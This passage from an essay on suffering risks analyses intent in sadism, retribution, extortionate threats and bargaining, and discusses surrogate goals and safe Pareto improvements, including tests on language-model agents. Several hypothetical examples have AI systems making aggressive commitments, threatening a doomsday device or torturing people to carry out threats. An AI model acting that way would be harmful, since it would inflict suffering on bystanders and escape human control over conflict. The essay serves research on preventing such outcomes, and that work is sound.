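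This pattern makes sense if the traits involve different aims. Psychopaths, as Buckels and colleagues describe them, hurt people mainly to get something else, and narcissists hurt people when someone threatens their ego. Neither has much reason to do a boring job to annoy a harmless stranger, but someone who wants the stranger to suffer does. Likewise, a psychopathic ruler would cause suffering when it was useful or when he didn't care, whereas a sadistic one would go out of his way to cause it.

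But the evidence for the difference is weak. Only 39 students had to work for the noise, and a gap between correlations of 0.40 and 0.22 could easily be chance in a group that small. When the researchers put all the traits into one analysis, the effect of sadism fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08), and leaving out gender weakened it further (p = 0.14). These results are too weak to support their conclusion that only sadists were willing to work to hurt an innocent person.

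Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019), in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, followed this up with eight studies of 2,255 people. Sadism again predicted aggression against both innocent people and provokers, even when the studies controlled for impulsivity, general aggressiveness and other dark traits. Sadistic people felt better while they were being aggressive, but only to the extent that they believed their target was suffering. This comes close to a removal test in the laboratory, since the pleasure goes when the perceived suffering does. It can't separate real suffering from apparent suffering, though, because the pleasure depended on what the aggressor believed. After the aggression, sadistic people tended to feel worse.

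Killing bugs is ambiguous evidence of sadism. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* describes other psychologists using the same kind of machine to study obedience, with an experimenter telling people to kill. Some participants may obey even though they dislike doing it. How people see the victim also matters. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a 2023 review, mentions an experiment in which people who saw themselves as more similar to bugs killed fewer of them. The review also cautions that most findings linking sadism to other personality traits are correlations, which don't show that one causes the other.

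### Cruelty that only looks sadistic

People can agree with many statements in sadism questionnaires without having a preference for suffering. The questionnaire in the bug study includes "I have humiliated others to keep them in line", which describes humiliation as a means of control. A newer questionnaire includes "Watching a fist-fight excites me", and Buhler objects that people can enjoy a fight without enjoying the pain. Foulkes objects to another statement in the same questionnaire, "I know how to hurt someone with words alone", because everyone knows how to do this, including people who never would.

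Buhler lists "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people" among the solid indicators of sadism, whereas Foulkes thinks it has more to do with controlling one's emotions or reacting to provocation. Much of this disagreement comes from their different definitions of sadism. An angry man may want someone to suffer without expecting to enjoy it, which meets Buhler's definition but not Foulkes's. If he only wants to hurt someone to make them stop, he meets neither definition.

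*Disentangling Counter-Empathy* (2025) suggests that the problem affects total scores as well as single items. People who scored high on one of the most detailed sadism scales were more willing to inflict the kind of emotional harm they had read about in short stories (r = 0.37), but only slightly more likely to feel good about reading them (r = 0.13). The scale no longer predicted good feelings about emotional harm once the analysis controlled for a separate measure of the emotional side of sadism. So a high score may identify someone who is ready to be cruel but doesn't especially like it.

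Some crimes are better evidence because they leave few other motives. Buhler points to criminals who kidnapped strangers and tortured them in new and elaborate ways, knowing they would soon kill them. Such a torturer gains no information and can't be teaching a lesson to someone who is about to die, but he may still want power. Foulkes notes that in violent sexual crimes the victim's suffering is also a sign that the offender is in control, and doubts that anyone can tell whether the suffering or the control arouses him. On the middle reading, he intends the victim's terror whether he wants it as an end in itself or as a means of proving his power.

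Less extreme cases are common online. Some people send flashing images to people with epilepsy, hoping to trigger a seizure. Their only obvious reward is knowing or imagining that it worked. *Troll story*, a study of online trolling, found that psychopathy and sadism both predicted how motivated people were to troll at that moment, but only sadism still predicted it in a further check of the results.

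Under Buhler's definition, a cat that plays with an injured bird is a sadist only if it understands that the bird is suffering and values that suffering, however cruel the play looks. Buhler doubts that cats meet this condition.

### Bullfights and gladiators

Baumann cites gladiator fights and public executions as evidence that many people enjoy violent entertainment, which he classes as a source of incidental s-risks. That classification is right only if the spectators want something other than the victims' pain.

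A bullfight hurts the bull. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Bullfighting and rodeos*, men on horseback first weaken it with lances, and others on foot stick barbed darts into its shoulder so that it lowers its head. After a series of formal passes with the cape, the matador tries to drive his sword between its shoulder blades into the aorta. He wins more acclaim the more danger he puts himself in, and most bullfighters are gored at least once a season. *¿Viva la muerte?* draws on interviews with bullfighters, enthusiasts and breeders to examine how such bloody events came to count as art. It treats the staged death of men as well as animals as part of the events' appeal.

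Courage, danger and even death are different from pain. If a breeder produced bulls that charged, bled and died like any others but felt nothing, enthusiasts who came for the matador's skill and nerve would lose nothing they cared about. Buhler similarly argues that people enjoy bullfights because they are watching something impressive and have little empathy for the bull. On this account, the bull's pain is a side effect for the audience, though it could still be a means for the men in the ring if the barbs work partly by enraging the animal.

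The Roman spectator who would feel cheated by fake wounds is now harder to classify. He may want real suffering, or only a contest that somebody can really lose. If he stayed home after learning that the gladiators had taken a drug that left them able to fight and die but unable to feel pain, then he had been coming for the pain.

Real audiences are surely mixed. According to *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, sadism predicts how much people enjoy violent videos even after controlling for the other dark traits. But *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression* describes pleasure in media violence and similar entertainment as widely shared across cultures, which means many of the people who enjoy it can't be unusually sadistic.

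Sadists don't always need real victims. *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* found that people with higher sadism scores played more violent games. Higher scores were associated with a less negative mood after a violent game but not after a non-violent one, although no one had suffered in either. The link between sadism scores and positive mood was about the same for both kinds of game.

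An entertainment s-risk could depend on a few customers' wish for suffering. For example, a vast simulated arena with sentient characters might stay in business only because enough people paid extra for real pain. The same show could be an agential or an incidental risk, depending on whether people would still pay for a painless version.

Public executions fit least well among Baumann's examples, because some spectators come for entertainment but others come to see a criminal get what he deserves. Baumann treats vengeance for wrongdoing as a cause of agential s-risks.

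### Retribution with deterrence held fixed

The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that wrongdoers deserve punishment and that this is reason enough to punish them, even if it does no other good. In *The Moral Worth of Retribution* (1987), he imagines a murderer who has had a genuine religious conversion and is no longer a danger to anyone. The authorities could pretend to punish him and pay him to keep quiet, which would deter others just as well as real punishment. Moore expects most readers to feel that the authorities should punish him anyway.

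The example works like the second step of the removal test, applied to punishment instead of suffering. Anyone who feels that something is still missing values punishment for its own sake.

But punishment is not the same as suffering. Suppose four judges each sentence a thief to five years in prison. The public will believe that the thief served the full sentence whatever happens, so deterrence stays the same. The judges want different things, and the table gives their reactions to three possible outcomes.

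| What the judge wants | The thief goes free and is happy | The thief goes to prison and is content there | The thief goes free but is miserable for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| To deter other thieves | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| To take away the thief's liberty | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| The thief to suffer | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| The thief to suffer as a punishment from the court | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

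All four might call themselves tough on crime, and the last three might say that the thief is getting what he deserves. But the judge who wants to take away the thief's liberty does not seek his misery, so any misery he feels in prison is a side effect.

The last judge can't truthfully say that he wants justice and not suffering, because in his view justice partly consists in the thief's suffering. Bell, by contrast, could truthfully say that he wants surrender and not hunger.

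Theologians met the same difficulty when they discussed whether the saints in heaven enjoy watching the damned. Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, quote Aquinas's statement that the blessed "will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked". The *Summa Theologica* goes on to explain that they rejoice in the divine justice they see in the punishment and in their own escape, not in the punishment itself. That makes the saints less cruel, but if divine justice requires the punishment, they still could not want that justice without wanting the punishment too.

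Many retributivists would resent Buhler's use of the word "sadism" for this. Moore denies that their judgement has to come from cruelty or resentment, and suggests that people imagine having committed the crime themselves and consider how guilty they would feel and what they would think they deserved. Unlike an indiscriminate sadist, a retributivist wants people to suffer only if they deserve it. If the thief turns out to be innocent, the judge will no longer want him to suffer, and the judge has no reason to wish that there were more thieves to punish. How much suffering a retributivist wants therefore depends on how many people he thinks are guilty and how much he thinks they deserve. This is why Althaus and colleagues worry about fanatics, who may believe that everyone who rejects their ideology deserves to suffer without limit.

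### Do people punish for desert or deterrence?

Ordinary people seem to care about desert more than they realise. In experiments published by Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson in 2002, people read about crimes and chose sentences for them. Participants said they approved of deterrence, but they paid little attention to facts that matter for it, such as how hard a crime was to detect. They gave longer sentences mainly when the crime was morally worse.

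Buhler quotes a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. The review cites later work by Carlsmith and Darley, and adds that people in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Vengeful people also often feel less safe from future harm than others, which would be odd if they took revenge for protection. People asked why they took revenge do mention deterrence, but this may be a justification they think of afterwards.

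However, the review also found that people feel better about revenge when it has brought about a positive change. For them, the offender's suffering may be partly a means of getting a message across. The research also doesn't settle whether people want offenders to suffer or only to lose their liberty. Someone who chooses ten years in prison for a murderer might be any of the last three judges.

The desire for revenge may still have arisen because people known to retaliate are less tempting to attack. Macé and colleagues consider this a likely explanation of human vengefulness. Their toy example from AI training suggests how such a desire could become excessive. In it, agents learn to cooperate because each would respond to a single betrayal by punishing the other forever. If the threat works, no agent betrays another and none carries out the punishment. The agents then never experience the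 consequences of its harshness, so nothing in their training makes it milder.

An agent with this history might come to value the punishment for its own sake. The removal test would then count the suffering as the agent's end, because the test depends on what the agent wants now, not why it came to want it.

### The harms that punishers do not intend

Legal theorists usually define punishment as something the state inflicts on purpose. Some retributivists infer that they don't have to justify the fear, loneliness and distress of prison life, because the state foresees these harms but doesn't intend them. The legal scholar Adam Kolber rejects this in *Unintentional Punishment* (2012). Anyone else who locked a person up in such conditions would have to justify all the harm they expected to cause. Kolber argues that the state must do so too, so a theory that justifies only the intended harms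 doesn't justify imprisonment.

In earlier work, Kolber imagined two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who serve equal sentences in identical conditions. Sensitive is in torment, while Insensitive copes quite well. A judge who wanted to take away their liberty would say they had received the same punishment, but one who wanted them to suffer would say Sensitive had received far more.

Kolber's argument is about justification, but it also raises a problem for Baumann's list, which gives excessive criminal punishment as an example of an agential s-risk. A future state could lock up an astronomical number of people, foresee that they would all be as wretched as Sensitive, and want only to keep them confined. On the middle reading, their suffering would be incidental, so Baumann's classification is right only if the people in charge want more than confinement.

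Althaus and colleagues list historical methods of execution designed to cause as much agony as possible, such as burning alive and *lingchi* (death by slow slicing). They also discuss the Gulag, the Nazi concentration camps and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng. Officials in these places used torture to frighten people, control them and extract information. But the suffering often seems to have gone beyond what these purposes required, which Althaus and colleagues take as a sign that retribution was also a motive. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the officials could also have misjudged how much cruelty it takes to frighten people, or enjoyed being cruel.

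### A survey on eternal punishment

Most people who want wrongdoers to suffer also want it to end eventually. To find out how many never want it to end, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed the answers of the 1,084 who passed their quality checks.

Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted participants as "consistent and concerning" on a statement if they agreed with it (5 or above), chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of all people deserve unbearable pain forever.

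| Statement, in paraphrase | United States, United Kingdom and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell does not exist, we should create it to make all evil people suffer for ever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain for ever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion alone can't explain the differences, since China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, is in the higher group and mostly Muslim Pakistan is in the lower one. Agreement that people should create hell correlated modestly with sadism (ρ = 0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (ρ = 0.26 to 0.37). More than half of the participants thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter thought that at least 7 percent does.

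Althaus and colleagues call the results concerning but urge caution. The participants came from online panels that don't represent their countries, the questions may have meant different things in different languages, and people paid per survey tend to rush. Many participants gave inconsistent answers, so the researchers set three conditions instead of one.

Careless clicking could account for part of the lower percentages, but not for a figure of 20 percent unless the clicking followed some pattern. Someone who answered at random would meet all three conditions about 4 percent of the time (3/7 × 1/11), because three of the seven points on the scale counted as agreement, "forever" was the last of eleven options, and almost any position on the percentage slider was at least 1 percent.

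The meaning of the sincere answers is less clear. People can agree with a sentence about hell without consequence, and a believer may agree only to affirm that God's punishments are just. Many people also have violent fantasies about punishment that they would never act on. Althaus and colleagues mention the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who is known for a compassionate view of human nature but opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of Hitler in endless torment.

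The questions also don't control for deterrence. A hell that everyone knew about would frighten people into behaving well, and some participants may have wanted it for that reason. The survey would come closer to Moore's thought experiment if participants had to say whether they would still create a hell that nobody outside it could ever discover.

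## Threats and what happens when they are carried out

Someone who wants a hell only to frighten people into behaving well would prefer it to stay empty, since anyone sent there would be someone the threat had failed to deter. People who make threats usually hope, in the same way, that fear will be enough. When it isn't, carrying out the threat can cause suffering that neither side wanted.

A fifth general, Evans, camps outside a town and announces that he will burn its crops unless it hands over its silver. The silver is worth 4 to him and 4 to the town. If he burned the crops, the town would lose 10, mostly through hunger, and Evans would lose 1 in oil and labour. He is indifferent to the hunger.

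| What happens | Evans | The town |
|---|---|---|
| Evans makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The town hands over the silver | 4 | −4 |
| The town refuses and Evans burns the crops | −1 | −10 |

If the town gives in with probability *p*, and Evans always burns the crops when it refuses, the threat is worth

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1

to him. This is positive whenever *p* is above 20 percent, so a threat can pay even if it will probably fail. At *p* = 0.3, Evans gains 0.5 on average, and the town goes hungry seven times in ten. The 10 that the town stands to lose doesn't appear in his sum at all. It matters to him only because a bigger loss is more frightening.

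If the town thinks Evans will burn the crops with probability *q*, refusing costs it 10*q* on average and paying costs it 4, so it should refuse when *q* is below 40 percent. Suppose Evans thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the town will pay, and the town thinks there is a 30 percent chance that he will burn the crops. Given these beliefs, it is sensible for Evans to make the threat and for the town to refuse, and the crops burn. If the town had paid 1 instead, Evans would have been better off by 2 and the town by 9.

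### Commitment and misjudged resolve

War is costly, so there is usually some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders who reason well still fail to reach one, and gave two main answers. States know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to lie about them. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

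Evans and the town face the first difficulty. The town will say it would rather starve than pay even if it is about to give in, so Evans learns nothing from hearing it. The town likewise learns nothing when Evans swears that he is serious, because he would swear it even if he were bluffing.

A verbal threat is especially weak here because Evans has no reason to carry it out once the town has refused. Burning the crops would leave him 1 worse off and gain him nothing. If he waited until then to decide, he would leave, and a town that knew this would refuse. To make the threat credible, he has to commit to it in advance, perhaps by staking his reputation on it in front of his army, or by giving the torches to a lieutenant and riding out of reach. But a commitment strong enough to frighten the town also means the crops will burn if the town refuses anyway.

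The town can commit itself as well, for instance by throwing its silver down a mine. If Evans hears about this in time, he won't make a threat. If he has already committed himself, the town starves. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems in the same position. Each binds a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource and finds out too late that the other has done the same. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands clash, but may fear that the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more.

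Jesse Clifton's earlier research agenda for the Center (2020) applied Fearon's kind of analysis to powerful AI systems, with credibility as one of its main topics. More intelligence doesn't obviously help, because the difficulty is partly about which of several reasonable bargains to settle on. More openness doesn't always help either. Macé and colleagues point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that AI systems that could read each other's code could verify promises to cooperate, but aggressive commitments would also become more believable and so more tempting to make.

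### The removal test at two moments

The removal test gives different answers depending on when one applies it. Once the town has refused and Evans lights his torch, his plan is worth −1 whether or not the burning causes hunger, so by this test the hunger looks like a side effect. The formal definitions of intention give an even worse result. They count only outcomes that give Evans a reason to act, and there are none because he would do better to leave the crops alone, so he apparently burns the fields without intending anything.

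His earlier policy was to threaten the town and burn the crops if it refused. With a 50 percent chance of success, this policy is worth 1.5. To apply the test, we remove the hunger and everything that depends on it. The town then has little to fear and no reason to pay, so the policy loses its value. If we restore the same chance of getting the silver, but not the hunger, the policy is worth 1.5 again, so by this test the hunger is a means.

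The second answer seems the better guide. A shop that offers refunds hopes few customers will ask for one, and it loses money on each one it pays. It still pays them deliberately, because the promise of refunds brings in customers and is worthless unless the shop keeps it. Evans likewise burns the crops because of the policy, unless he has since acquired a new reason. If the next town is watching, the hunger is a means of frightening that town. If the refusal has made him angry and he wants the townspeople to suffer for it, the hunger has become an end.

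Bennett's problem about the terror bomber recurs here. Evans needs the town to *believe* that it will go hungry. An equally convincing bluffer would collect the silver half the time and never pay for any oil, so his policy would be worth 2 instead of 1.5. Strictly speaking, Evans's means is the town's fear, and actual hunger is only what he must accept to be believable. This redescription helps him little, because if he cannot be believed without really being ready to starve the town, he has made himself ready to starve it on purpose.

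### Hoping never to act

Evans might still object that he never intended any hunger, since he always hoped the town would pay. The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined the same thought about nuclear retaliation in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He imagined someone who can probably prevent a terrible attack, but only by sincerely intending to respond with a strike that would kill innocent people. If the attack came anyway, the strike would do no good and would be plainly wrong.

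Kavka noticed that the intention to retaliate has an effect even if no one ever acts on it, because it deters the attack. He concluded that it could be right to form an intention even though carrying it out would be wrong. He also doubted that a rational and decent person could form this intention, because they would know that they would have no good reason to strike when the time came. Such a person might first have to corrupt themselves by becoming someone who would strike.

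A later puzzle of Kavka's, from 1983, shows the psychological difficulty. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. They get the money in the morning and don't have to drink anything. Because they know this at midnight, it is hard to see how they could sincerely intend to drink. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka about deterrence. In his view, if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, it is rational to retaliate when the policy calls for it.

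Evans faces the choice Kavka described. He can bind himself from outside, with an oath or a lieutenant, or he can make himself vindictive enough to want to burn the crops if the town refuses. In the second case, a harm he first adopted as a means becomes an end. This is one way threats could lead people to want cruelty for its own sake.

American judges have disagreed about whether someone who is prepared to cause harm but hopes not to still intends it. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court considered a man convicted under a carjacking law that required an intent to kill or seriously injure. His armed accomplice testified that they had planned to take the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a hard time. Seven of the nine justices held that this met the law's intent requirement. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia argued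 that in ordinary English nobody "intends" something that depends on a condition they hope won't arise.

Scalia may be right about ordinary English, but the dispute is about people who never had to act on their threats. An accomplice who did shoot a driver for resisting could hardly say he hadn't meant to, even if he had hoped for an easy robbery. Likewise, when an s-risk results from a threat, someone has refused a demand and the threatener has carried out the threat. The threatener planned that harm in case of refusal, whatever outcome they would have preferred.

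### Agential, incidental or a class of its own

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann describes agents threatening others, whether for extortion or in an escalating conflict, as an important form of agential s-risk. DiGiovanni also classes conflict between AI systems as agential, but observes that it leaves all of them worse off after the fact.

The best reason for agreeing is that Evans chose to threaten the crops *because* losing them would hurt. If the town had full granaries, he would have looked for something else to burn. He also has a reason to threaten the worst harm he can. If he could threaten a harm of 20 instead of 10, the town should pay once it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he is serious, instead of 40 percent. Someone who makes threats may therefore gain a great deal from making the threatened suffering worse, whereas a factory farmer gains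 nothing from making animals suffer more. This gives threats a tendency towards extreme suffering that ordinary side effects lack.

Calling executed threats incidental relies on the narrow reading of intent, which would make Bell's siege incidental too. The argument is that nobody wanted the suffering for its own sake, and nobody benefits from it by the time it happens. Executed threats also fit Rozas's description of an incidental s-risk as an "unwanted result".

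Daniel's talk listed conflict as a separate route to s-risks, which suggests a third possibility. This view has some merit, because Evans would have no reason to burn anything on his own. Neither he nor the town has to be cruel, careless or bad at reasoning, and better information about each other might have saved the crops without changing what they wanted. However, these facts explain why the bargaining failed, and they don't settle what part the suffering played in anyone's plan.

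A class for conflict would also mix incidental and agential suffering, since on the middle reading a single failed negotiation can produce both. If the two AI systems that both demanded 60 percent went to war, people caught between them might suffer enormously. That suffering would be incidental because neither system had any use for it. If one system tortured people because it had threatened to do so unless the other gave way, their suffering would be agential.

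### Surrogate goals

Since Evans has no interest in the hunger itself, he might be given something else to threaten. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named the idea the following year. A *surrogate goal* is a new goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent originally cared about. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she arranges to care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still hand over her money, but if she refuses, the extortionist makes a sphere instead of killing her.

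People can't easily change what they care about, although Baumann wonders whether strong feelings about burning flags or holy books work a little like this. It is easier to instruct someone else. Suppose the town sends an envoy to negotiate, and pays him so that he dreads Evans burning a purse of Evans's own money exactly as much as he dreads the crops burning. The purse holds 0.9. Evans can now threaten to burn either the purse or the crops, and the envoy is equally likely to give in to either threat.

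| | Evans threatens the crops | Evans threatens to burn the purse |
|---|---|---|
| The envoy gives in | Evans 4, town −4 | Evans 4, town −4 |
| The envoy refuses | Evans −1, town −10 | Evans −0.9, town 0 |
| Average, if the envoy gives in half the time | Evans 1.5, town −7 | Evans 1.55, town −2 |

Evans does slightly better by threatening the purse, so he should do that. A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, so the town still loses its silver half the time, but nobody goes hungry.

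The method depends on the envoy taking the substitute seriously. If he gave in to threats against the crops half the time but to threats against the purse only 30 percent of the time, the purse would be worth just 0.57 to Evans, who would go back to threatening the crops. The cost of carrying out the threat matters too. If burning the purse cost exactly 1, Evans would have no reason to prefer either threat, so the purse holds a little less. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the tie can also be broken by making the agent a little less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. The drawback is that some threateners may not notice the surrogate goal and may make the old threat anyway.

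Evans also has to believe that the envoy really cares about the purse. After adopting a surrogate goal, an agent has a strong incentive to hide it, since news of it invites threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. If Evans thought the surrogate goal was a trick, he would threaten the crops, and the town would be no better off than before.

The surrogate goal also shouldn't interfere with the agent's other decisions when there is no threat. An envoy who dreaded burning money in general might waste the town's funds on protecting banks from fire. Baumann's sphere avoids this problem because it is so odd that nobody would make one except to carry out a threat. Alternatively, the agent could care about the surrogate only when someone uses it as a threat, though this requires a reliable way of telling threats from ordinary trade. The surrogate must also be separate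 from the original goal. If Alice had chosen "prevent murder", a single death threat would have targeted both goals. It also helps if the surrogate has no upper limit, so that an extortionist who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

Baumann wants the change to leave threats about as attractive as they were before. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish the agent for adopting it by attacking the original goal. If it made them more attractive, there would be more extortion. This balance is hard to strike when the threatener has private information. Baumann lists this as a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and models it mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). For example, burning crops might turn the neighbouring towns against Evans and really cost him 3. With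 a 30 percent chance of success, threatening the crops would lose him 0.9 on average, so he wouldn't do it. But he could threaten to burn the purse and gain 0.57 on average. The surrogate goal would then have cost the town some of its silver without saving any crops.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Surrogate goals are one type of what Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, called *safe* Pareto improvements. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave everyone at least as well off however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. The parties don't have to predict the outcome or agree on what would be fair.

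In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army to claim it or only defend its own borders. If both claim the desert, they fight a devastating war, which even brilliant strategists may fail to avoid. The countries could instead tell their commissions to raise no armies, to choose only whether to send their leader to claim the desert, and to treat rival claims as if they were as bad as war.

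| The commissions' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs with leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only one claims it | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions now face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should make it in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only this and that nobody picks an option that is worse whatever the other side does. If each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, as it would in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the chance of war is one in sixteen, and avoiding it raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries benefit from the new instructions even if they don't know how likely war is. Each country makes its instructions depend on the other's, since otherwise one could send an army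 against an undefended neighbour.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares such arrangements to single combat, in which two armies let their champions fight and accept the result. It also describes a version for AI systems, which could agree to abide by the outcome of a simulated war.

### Would both sides agree?

A change that leaves everyone better off under their old strategies may still tempt them to adopt new ones. Once the town council knows that it can only lose silver, it might pick a very stubborn envoy. Evans could foresee this and refuse in advance to accept any substitute, so that the council would have to worry about its own crops when choosing an envoy. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. In its agenda, the center considers requiring that an agent's demands stay the same whether or not the other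 side takes part, or, more strictly, that they match what the agent would have demanded had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't. An agent that demands 60 percent from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 percent had it known that the other side wouldn't take part, meets the first requirement but not the second.

Timing may therefore matter. An envoy who already dreads the burning purse when he decides how stubborn to be has something to lose. The council has no such loss to fear if it fixes his stubbornness before adding the surrogate goal.

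Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the justification. Even if a surrogate goal is better for the town than its usual way of bargaining, another option might be better still. If the town could convincingly commit never to pay, Evans would gain nothing by threatening it, and the town would keep both its silver and its crops. Whether this commitment is wise depends on how Evans would react. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for tougher measures falls on the surrogate.

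Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who independently had a similar idea, objected that the new goal would not last. An agent that dreads platinum spheres has the same reason to protect itself from threats about spheres as it once had to protect its life. It might adopt another surrogate or stop caring about spheres. Baumann replies that the agent could also come to care about keeping its new values. A commenter on his essay proposes choosing something that sometimes happens anyway and is easy to prevent. An agent that dreaded such a thing would have a reason to go on caring about it, because if it stopped caring, it would also stop preventing it.

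DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, instead let the parties renegotiate. Each party keeps its demand, but if the demands clash, each proposes a less destructive outcome. If the proposals match, they accept that outcome. In an illustration from the Center's agenda, one AI system demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80 percent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. If they renegotiate, they still struggle for control, but without setting off the device.

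DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each party would prefer to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. For the town, that would mean losing at most 4 instead of 10. The assumptions are demanding. The parties must commit independently, be able to check how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and not expect those who refuse to take part to bargain harder against those who do.

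Other recent work examines what kinds of commitment are enough. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can verify only afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments. In one of their schemes, two drivers are heading towards each other, and each can swerve or not. A crash has a payoff of −9 for each driver, and every other outcome has a combined payoff of 6. Instead of deciding on the road, each driver writes down what they would have done. If both write that they would not have swerved, nobody crashes, but together they pay 24 to an outsider, which lowers their combined payoff from 6 to −18, the same as in a crash.

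This keeps each driver as afraid of a clash as before, so their choices stay the same, even though it seems absurd to agree to. The drivers gain whatever happens because the outsider, who is making an ordinary bet, pays for this right in advance. If each driver would refuse to swerve one time in six, the right is worth 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67. Selling it at that price raises their average total from 5.33 to 6, the most they could get.

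Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common than earlier methods had. But it also tended to make agreeing on *which* improvement to use harder, since players could bargain over the gains. Because the payoffs were random, these results give little evidence of how often such improvements would exist in real conflicts.

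### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents that run on language models can adopt a surrogate goal, which here means responding to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements attacking a business, and a threat to burn the same amount of money. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, as did a procedure in which the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and then responds without access to the original. The researchers withheld the original partly because a model shown the harmless threat might be less likely to give in.

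They also checked 1,216 situations in which money might burn for other reasons. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices in these situations by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The results are encouraging, but the models date from 2023 and 2024 and could only give in or refuse. The scenarios also supplied the threats, so they don't show whether a real threatener would choose to burn money instead of doing harm.

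Some threateners would certainly refuse the purse. Evans accepts it because the hunger was only a means, so offering it to him is much like carrying out the second step of the removal test in real life. A general who valued the town's hunger at 0.5 for its own sake would lose only 0.5 by burning the crops, so he would switch to the purse only if it held less than that. Cole, who valued the garrison's hunger at 6, would have no use for the purse. If he hated the town as much, he would gain 5 by burning its crops and only 4 by taking its silver, so he would hope the town refused his demand.

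## Cruelty used as a tool

If the town hands over its silver, Evans doesn't have to burn it down. Other plans work only if somebody is in pain. A jailer who beats a prisoner to make him sign a confession is relying on the pain to get the signature. This is *instrumental cruelty*, which means inflicting suffering as a means to a further goal, such as obedience or information. The jailer need not enjoy it or bear the prisoner any ill will.

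Many deliberate acts hurt people without being cruel in this sense. Before 1846, surgeons usually amputated legs while the patient was awake. They needed to remove the leg, and the pain was a side effect. After a public demonstration in Boston showed that ether could make patients unconscious, surgeons elsewhere adopted it within months. The jailer would have no use for ether, because he needs the pain to make the prisoner sign.

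One can apply the removal test by imagining a perfect anaesthetic that removes the victim's suffering but leaves the blows and injuries unchanged. If the plan would then fail, it depended on the suffering. If it would still succeed, the suffering was a by-product, even though the agent deliberately did the thing that hurt. Systems of forced labour usually involve both kinds of suffering.

### Whips and scales

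How far slavery fits DiGiovanni's picture of mostly unintentional suffering, with corporal punishment as the exception, depends on what slaveholders used punishment for.

On many cotton plantations, overseers used whipping to enforce a daily quota. Solomon Northup, a free man in New York until kidnappers sold him into slavery, described the system from experience in *12 Years a Slave* (1853). According to an extract published by the New Jersey State Library, overseers whipped a newcomer on his first day to make him pick as fast as he could, and weighed his cotton that night. He then had to pick the same weight every day, and they whipped him if he fell short. Experienced pickers had to bring in at least 200 pounds a day.

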